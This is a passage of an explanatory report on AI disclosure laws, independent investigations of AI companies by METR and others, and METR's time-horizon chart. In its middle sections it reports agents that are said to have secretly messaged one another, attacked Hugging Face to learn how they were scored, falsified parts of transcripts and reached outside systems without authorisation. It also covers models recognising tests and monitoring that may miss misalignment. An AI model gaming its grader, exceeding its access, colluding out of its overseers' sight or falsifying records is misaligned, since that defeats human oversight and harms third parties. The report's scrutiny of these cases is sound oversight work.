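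But the researchers had also switched from searching for information to asking companies for it. If the embarrassment of a bad score in 2023 had driven the improvement, companies scored that year should have done much better in 2024 than companies new to the index. They did only about one point better. The newcomers may have differed in other ways, and they had been able to read the first edition. Still, the result suggests that asking companies directly for specific facts did more than the earlier public score.

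Asking companies for reports works only if they agree to answer. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers approached sent a report, but in 2025 seven of 23 did. One of those that refused said it was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers that year all sell mainly to businesses.

Pressure from customers may explain why some companies disclose much more than others. The four companies in the 2025 index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the other nine averaged 29. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of that model's legal risk, so it has reason to ask about the training data. Some developers told the researchers that they took part in the index because of customers' questions. But a company that describes its training data in detail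 may help authors who are suing it for copyright infringement, and a high score wouldn't make up for that.

### Whether required disclosure improves conduct

A company can publish more without behaving any better. The 2024 edition of the index describes a case from face recognition. In 2017, researchers tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that they worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year after the results came out, all three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had gaps as large as the first three had started with. This is good evidence that publicity can change conduct. But the researchers had tested the systems themselves rather than scoring what the companies disclosed, so they measured something close to what they wanted to improve.

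There is much less evidence on laws that require AI companies to disclose, because the laws are so new. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored 11 points higher on the 2025 index than those that did not. But the code appeared halfway through the scoring, so the gap more likely arose because relatively open companies chose to sign. Wan and colleagues find that Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, matching the code, so Google has changed what it writes and perhaps what it tests.

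SB 53 affects conduct more directly, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If a company commits to running certain tests before releasing a model and then skips them, the attorney general can take it to court. The White House commitments could not be enforced this way. But under SB 53 the company writes its own rules, and a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. A lawyer might well advise replacing "we will test every model for this danger" with "we will consider appropriate testing". The attorney general can punish a false statement or a broken promise, but SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard for what a company promises.

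### Disclosure in place of stronger rules

Some critics fear that disclosure lets companies and politicians avoid stricter regulation. Companies can point to their reports when someone proposes limiting what they do. The index's researchers list this tactic, known as transparency-washing, among the dangers of their work. Critics at EleutherAI argued that the index rests on the industry's premise that nobody should press companies for disclosures that would hurt them commercially. In his earlier version of the critique, Lambert wrote that adopting the index as regulation would be "a textbook example of regulatory capture".

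California's recent history fits this account. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties of care. A year later he signed SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure, and legislators who are asked for more can now reply that the state has already acted. But this doesn't show that the weaker law displaced the stronger one, because the veto came first. Without SB 53, California might have had neither law.

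The opposing argument is that regulators need facts before they can write good rules. A state that doesn't know how often models evade their developers' controls can't sensibly decide how strict its rules should be. Incident reports could also help stronger laws pass, since legislators act more readily on a documented failure than on a forecast.

This argument is persuasive if somebody has to act on the disclosed facts. SB 53 does little to require this. From 2027, it requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers. It does not say what level of reported danger should lead to new duties, and it gives no official the power to delay a release. If a company sends the Office of Emergency Services an alarming summary, the office can pass it on to the legislature or the governor, but any new restriction would need another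 law.

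## Outside investigators inside AI companies

AI companies use their strongest models internally before selling them, and they never sell some of them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider who tests only products on sale misses such models and may misjudge how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that its internal models' scores make this interpretation untenable.

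Outsiders need a company's permission to see these models' results. METR, the nonprofit that also measures public models, got permission several times in 2026. It first ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It later studied OpenAI and Anthropic individually and in more depth, on terms that varied a good deal.

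### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking exercises when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 28 July, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent researchers to look for the causes. OpenAI gave METR access on the evening of 29 July.

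Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received exercises that were mistakenly made impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that they joined the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

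People had believed that one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigation therefore changed the public account of a serious incident within weeks.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators but invited them back twice, the second time to supply more transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. They ended up with six days on the premises and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning (the text a model writes as it works through a task). Even if all three people had worked all six days, each would have had about 70 extremely long transcripts to read per day. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts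 that METR evaluated.

OpenAI decided what the investigation covered. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Readers can therefore learn a lot about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI responded well. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

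OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

Outside scrutiny can also help a company find problems while it is preparing material for the investigators. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company was collecting transcripts for METR in August when it noticed that the search had missed some, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

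### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes its own assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period to 15 July, rates the risk from misalignment as low, up from a previous rating of "very low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that rating for METR. The reviewers had much less to work with than the team at OpenAI because they relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They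 called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

How long the low rating stays accurate depends partly on the reason for it. If safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, but if the models' limited abilities keep it low, the rating could be out of date after the next release or two. Tests may not reveal the change, because models increasingly recognise them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

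Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. But Anthropic had already removed some examples from the public version of its own report. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without them, readers of the public version can't judge how much weaker it was.

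Even an unused veto can mislead readers, because they can't know whether companies have blocked the harshest reviews and made the published ones milder on average than the full set. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked any, and the criticism it allowed is some evidence that it hasn't. METR (2026) had also published a review in May that found an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR then published an updated review in anticipation of changes to that report.

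### How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research

If AI helps a company build better AI, progress could keep speeding up. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, to find out how far this had gone. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the evidence METR saw: test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 people. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

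Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The last column of the table shows how many months a year of current progress would have taken at the old pace, under each estimate.

| Basis | Speed compared with the old pace | Months of old progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | 24 (16–36) |
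| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | 23 (18–34) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 | 17 |

The analysis of test scores uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An estimate of speed depends on the distances between models, which are the less reliable feature of that scale, so the wide range in the third row is unsurprising. METR said most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The team's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish.

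METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Brinsa suggests that the staff figure can be so much higher than the overall speedup partly because an experiment may take an afternoon to set up and then have to wait for a training run.

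METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", a phrase Brinsa quotes.

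The gap is most serious for the forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which may be the most important finding for anyone deciding whether to act soon. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. An outside economist who suspects that computing power or good ideas will run short can't check how METR dealt with that possibility.

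METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private data. The public statement was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

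Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the study came out shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Investors may welcome news that a company is moving twice as fast, so Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish that figure isn't strong evidence that it would allow one that hurt its business.

### The case for evidence transparency

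Ajeya Cotra works at METR and was one of the investigators at OpenAI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay in her own name, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" AI companies' safety claims, because scientists have no settled way to measure the risk that people lose control of AI and the companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks investigators should first produce more evidence, and should aim for evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators aren't lying, but could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

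She expects three benefits:

- AI companies could learn from one another. Competitors find it legally and socially hard to share details in private, so they already read each other's public reports for ideas on training and monitoring. Those reports rarely contain enough detail to copy.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain less from speed, so they may strike a different balance between the two.
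- The public could judge the evaluators. A company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one if the evaluator had to show its evidence and methods.

METR, Cotra's employer, would probably get more work and influence if companies followed her advice. But the third benefit would also expose METR to criticism, so the proposal is not simply self-serving.

She thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to her ideal, and writes that a careful reader's interpretation of it is "about as good as mine". That seems generous, since she had access to over a thousand unredacted transcripts, while readers got 30 direct extracts and a set of paraphrases. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code. Since AI agents did much of the reading, another team can't easily check whether different instructions would have led the agents to different conclusions.

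The day before Cotra's essay appeared, the Washington think tank Brookings published a piece on the same problem, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which asks how to make the access that AI companies have promised outside evaluators produce useful results. METR's work illustrates the difference between access and evidence. The October reviewers saw only one document and published their review without redactions, while the November team saw far more but had to leave out most of its best evidence. These are only two cases, but the pattern makes sense because a company that shows an evaluator more sensitive material has more to remove before publication.

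Greater access can still improve the evaluator's judgement, and a well-informed verdict has some value even when readers can't see the evidence, especially for those who already trust METR. The November study contains little that would change the mind of a sceptic who thinks METR is too alarmed or too friendly to Anthropic.

### Reasons for secrecy

In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic said the November redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

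This is a reasonable argument for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, because an explanation of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help its rivals do the same. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the redactions protect its lead over those rivals. Outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction. The argument is stronger for redacting an analysis of what holds research back, which could help others do research faster, than for redacting a detailed account of how a company monitors its agents, which would mostly help rivals become safer.

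A company can also show the full evidence to officials in confidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but he supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give the evidence to people with the power to act on it, but it would not let Cotra's outside scientists look for mistakes.

Every outside organisation that holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a good reason to restrict who holds the raw data and how they store it, but not a reason to withhold findings that would be harmless if published.

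Some findings are dangerous in themselves. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep messages and payments secure. According to a *New York Times* story relayed by Digg (2026) in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the National Security Agency, the US intelligence agency for codes, responded by asking both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the companies announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

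Secrecy is useful here because attackers could exploit a published weakness before engineers repair it. Most of that danger goes away after the repair, so the secrecy can end then. Until then, a bank can't check whether the threat is remote. It has to trust two companies with reputations to protect and an agency that both makes and breaks codes. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, keeping the findings secret gives engineers time to make repairs, but the repairs are still necessary.

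The redactions in the November study have no such end date. Anthropic could release the figures after a fixed delay, when rivals would gain less from them. But a government deciding whether to intervene in 2027 needs to know how fast AI research is accelerating now.

### Investigators who need an invitation

METR depends on the companies for access much more than for money. It takes no payment for its assessments, and donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use during the Hugging Face investigation, equal to 0.6% of those commitments. Losing access would hurt METR more than losing this support, because donations can't buy transcripts that a company won't share.

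METR says in a footnote to the Hugging Face report that the investigators knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its substantive claims, but some sentences might have been sharper if it had had a legal right to be there.

Investigators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this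 and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence who is right, because they would need to see what these three employees shared to judge whether they broke the rules on confidential information. A company has to be able to enforce those rules, even against people who share information for good reasons. But whichever account is true, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with METR, because few people will risk their jobs when the line between helping an evaluator and leaking is unclear.

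OpenAI continued to work with METR in public. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities. It is much harder for outsiders to find out whether OpenAI's staff still speak to METR as freely as before.

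## METR's time-horizon chart and how to read it

METR's best-known work is a chart of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The nonprofit first published it in March 2025 and has built it mostly from tests of public models, so it rarely needs an invitation from an AI company. Each point is one model. The horizontal axis shows the model's release date, and the vertical axis shows its time horizon at a 50% success rate, measured in human working time on a logarithmic scale.

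The chart appeals to people because its unit is human time, and an hour's work is easier to picture than a score of 62% on a programming benchmark. But many readers misinterpret the number because it depends on which people were timed, what tasks they did and how often the model failed.

### Timing people, then models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take humans between one second and about 30 hours.

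| Human time | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to a new format, given examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

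METR turns such tasks into a time horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it run commands and edit files, attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. A program scores every attempt, and METR's staff review any that look like cheating.
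3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The geometric mean limits the influence of slow testers. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks, METR has no valid human times and relies on an expert's estimate.

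The curve in step 3 is a logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b*(log₂ *t* − log₂ *h*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same proportion as going from ten hours to twenty.

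METR's results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, can be used to calculate *b*. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short posts, reports a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. For the formula to give 0.8 at 25 minutes, the exponential must equal 0.25, so *b* × log₂(137/25) = ln 4. The ratio 137/25 is 5.48, or 2.45 doublings, so *b* = 1.386/2.45, or about 0.565. With *h* and *b* known, the formula gives GPT-5's chance of completing a task of any length.

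| Human time | Compared with the 50% horizon | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | one sixteenth | 91% |
| 34 minutes | one quarter | 76% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | equal | 50% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | four times | 24% |
| 36 hours 32 minutes | sixteen times | 9% |

GPT-5 therefore had about a one in four chance on tasks four times longer than its horizon. That figure depends on the 80% horizon. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argues that the 80% horizons for METR's models are off by an order of magnitude. GPT-5's true value could only be lower, because an 80% horizon ten times longer would exceed the 50% horizon. If it were 2.5 minutes, *b* would be about 0.24 and the chance on the nine-hour task would be 38%. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, concedes in a January 2026 note for METR that the 80% horizon was "kind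 of an afterthought". A curve with two adjustable numbers can't fit the easy and the hard tasks separately.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR does not use release dates to estimate time horizons. METR plots each horizon against the release date only afterwards, so the method does not build in the exponential trend.

### The November 2026 update

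In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. Results from later models supported this suspicion, and Kwa wrote in a note that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which implies a doubling every three and a half months.

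METR began to run out of long tasks. Its task set was saturating, the same problem that makes other benchmarks useless and that the chart was supposed to avoid. In January 2026 METR released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, but it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

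METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

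A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold. At the seven-month rate, a horizon of 50 minutes in March 2025 would have reached about five hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A 40-hour week is eight times that. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in spring 2027, if the pace held.

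The margins of error are wide, however. Before the update, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Very long tasks are also harder to measure, because timing several experts for a week each is expensive and METR has to estimate more of the human times. If the tasks thought to take 40 hours really take 20, GPT-6 Astra's gain over Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 4.6 doublings rather than 5.6, and the average doubling time over those 18 months would be 3.9 months rather than 3.2. Even with this twofold error in the horizon, growth would be much faster than the original trend.

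The models did worse on work that needs judgement. In one task, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who doubts that AI will transform society quickly, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

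Training probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of work. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. A program could also check almost all of METR's earlier tasks, because METR needed to score them automatically. Kwa acknowledges that companies can train models on anything a program can grade, and that a test-maker who wants automatic grading without overstating real-world ability therefore has to build more realistic tasks than the companies do.

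### What the horizon does not mean

METR corrects the most common misunderstandings in Kwa's note and in the questions and answers on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

- A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The two hours are a person's working time, and when a model succeeds it is usually several times faster.
- It doesn't cover every kind of two-hour job. Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer they are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.
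- The human in the comparison is a skilled newcomer, such as a freelancer on the first day of a contract. An employee who knows the project would often be much faster.
- A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because people or models could do them separately. METR means a single piece of work whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.
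- A small lead over another model means very little. Kwa sees no sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The most consequential misunderstanding is about reliability. A manager who hears that a model has a two-hour horizon may give it two-hour tasks, and it will fail about half of them. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. For GPT-5, the formula gives a 98% horizon of about 70 seconds. That number is a guess, because METR has too few short tasks to measure such high reliability, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

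The failures are also unevenly spread. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. Trying again therefore helps much less than a 50% success rate suggests. It would be more useful for a user to know which tasks the model always fails, but the time horizon doesn't show this.

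Doubling the horizon also does not double the work that a company can hand over to a model. A model with a longer horizon may need help less often, but Kwa expects its remaining failures to be more complicated and to take people longer to fix. To estimate how much faster a team becomes, we would need data on how long its members spend writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them.

### How a careful paper became a misread picture

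Kwa and colleagues listed many of these limits in March 2025. They said their tasks differed systematically from real work, rated the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and warned that horizons could vary greatly between fields. But the paper's title referred to measuring AI's ability to complete "Long Tasks", which METR changed to "Long Software Tasks" in the conference version later that year.

Most people saw the chart without reading the paper. Gary Marcus notes in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the paper made no claim about tasks in general, but social media posts about it did. METR contributed to this by describing its measure, in its own summary, as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", without mentioning that they were software tasks or that the agents failed half the time. The chart also appeared in arguments about superintelligence and in the plans of investors, who had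 their own reasons to prefer a simple upward trend.

In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called METR's time-horizon chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that "people are reading too much into the graph". Derek Thompson quotes her and offers the general explanation that a measure becomes less precise as it becomes a meme. METR published a Q&A about the chart also in February, eleven months after the chart first appeared. The delay probably mattered, since a correction rarely reaches everyone who shared the original.

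The confusion continued in November. MIT Technology Review again said that people often misread the chart because its measure is complicated, and it featured the new judgement tasks prominently. But both Newsroom America and Faisal wrote that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The 2025 paper reported seven months, and four is roughly the figure Moss gives for the January 2026 version. Readers of either article would think the doubling time had barely changed, from four months to 3.6, when the reported figure has nearly halved.

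### The people behind the times

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that readers should discard the chart. He mainly criticizes the human completion times for HCAST, the set that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks and most of those lasting between one minute and several hours. METR had 286 successful human attempts at the HCAST tasks, about three per task. It recruited the testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50–100 an hour, plus bonuses. Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards slowness, which would make tasks look longer and the models more capable.

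The argument about pay is weaker than it first appears, because a tester who could move on to another paid task gained nothing by working slowly, and METR paid bonuses for success and for the fastest time. Witkin's point about expertise is stronger. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the same ratio applied to every task, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would equal 16 to 58 minutes of work for an insider.

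METR had published that comparison itself, and it says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication, but Kwa's note covers several of the same points without naming Witkin. Kwa's main defence is that the growth rate matters more than any single horizon. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same.

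Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be equal. An expert can't do a task of a few seconds much faster, but might finish an "eight-hour" task in one hour. In that case, the horizons of recent models are more exaggerated than those of early ones, and real growth is slower than the chart implies. He also suspects that some models had seen the answers. He could match 35 of the 46 HCAST task families with their documentation. He found that 11 of those consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another 10 consisted of public tasks.

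The effect of unequal errors depends on the range of the data. The original tasks run from one second to about 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000, or 16.7 doublings. Suppose the exaggeration grows steadily from nothing for the shortest tasks to tenfold for the longest. The real range would then be about 13.4 doublings, and the doubling time would rise from 7 months to 8.7. That is a substantial correction, but growth would still be exponential. Estimates of recent growth are more sensitive to such errors because they rest on a few doublings among the longest tasks. Kwa relays this concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who notes that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

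On 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the human times more directly in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR had treated each task's human time as exactly known. The check allowed for uncertainty where only a few people had succeeded or where METR had used an estimate, then recalculated everything.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty about the human times | Margins of error on the horizons widen by 14% |
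| Assume a systematic error as large as the differences between testers | Horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Any of the variations tried | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of 2.3 in either direction gives a time horizon anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours. The third row counts against Witkin's claim that the horizons are inflated. METR discards the times of people who gave up or failed, although a failure after six hours is evidence that the task takes more than six hours. Kwa defends this by arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

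The check supports METR's doubling time, but that figure would be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to its better testers, because the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. The check also does not cover leaked solutions or whether the tasks resemble real work.

### Longer tasks are not always harder

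The computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji told MIT Technology Review in February that a task isn't necessarily harder because it takes longer. Copying out a phone book, for example, takes longer than solving a good riddle but is easier. The time horizon makes sense only if the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for AI.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, while Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. METR's assumption was close to correct over most of the range, but a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours,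 also a factor of ten, took a much larger one.

The new curves predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly GPT-4's generation, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided. The correction therefore changes the estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than the current ranking.

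Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability on software tasks well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they are doubtful about extending it, because nothing guarantees that difficulty will keep rising evenly with task length beyond 30 hours. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises, horizons could shoot up without much improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply instead, real improvement could look like stagnation.

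Moss similarly finds that four plausible growth curves fit METR's data from early 2026 about equally well but give widely different forecasts. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. METR explained that results become more sensitive to ordinary technical choices when few tasks are hard enough to challenge the best models.

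### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite end. In most of them, the agent can recover from a single mistake. None involves other people, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Witkin points out that in the original study no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result.

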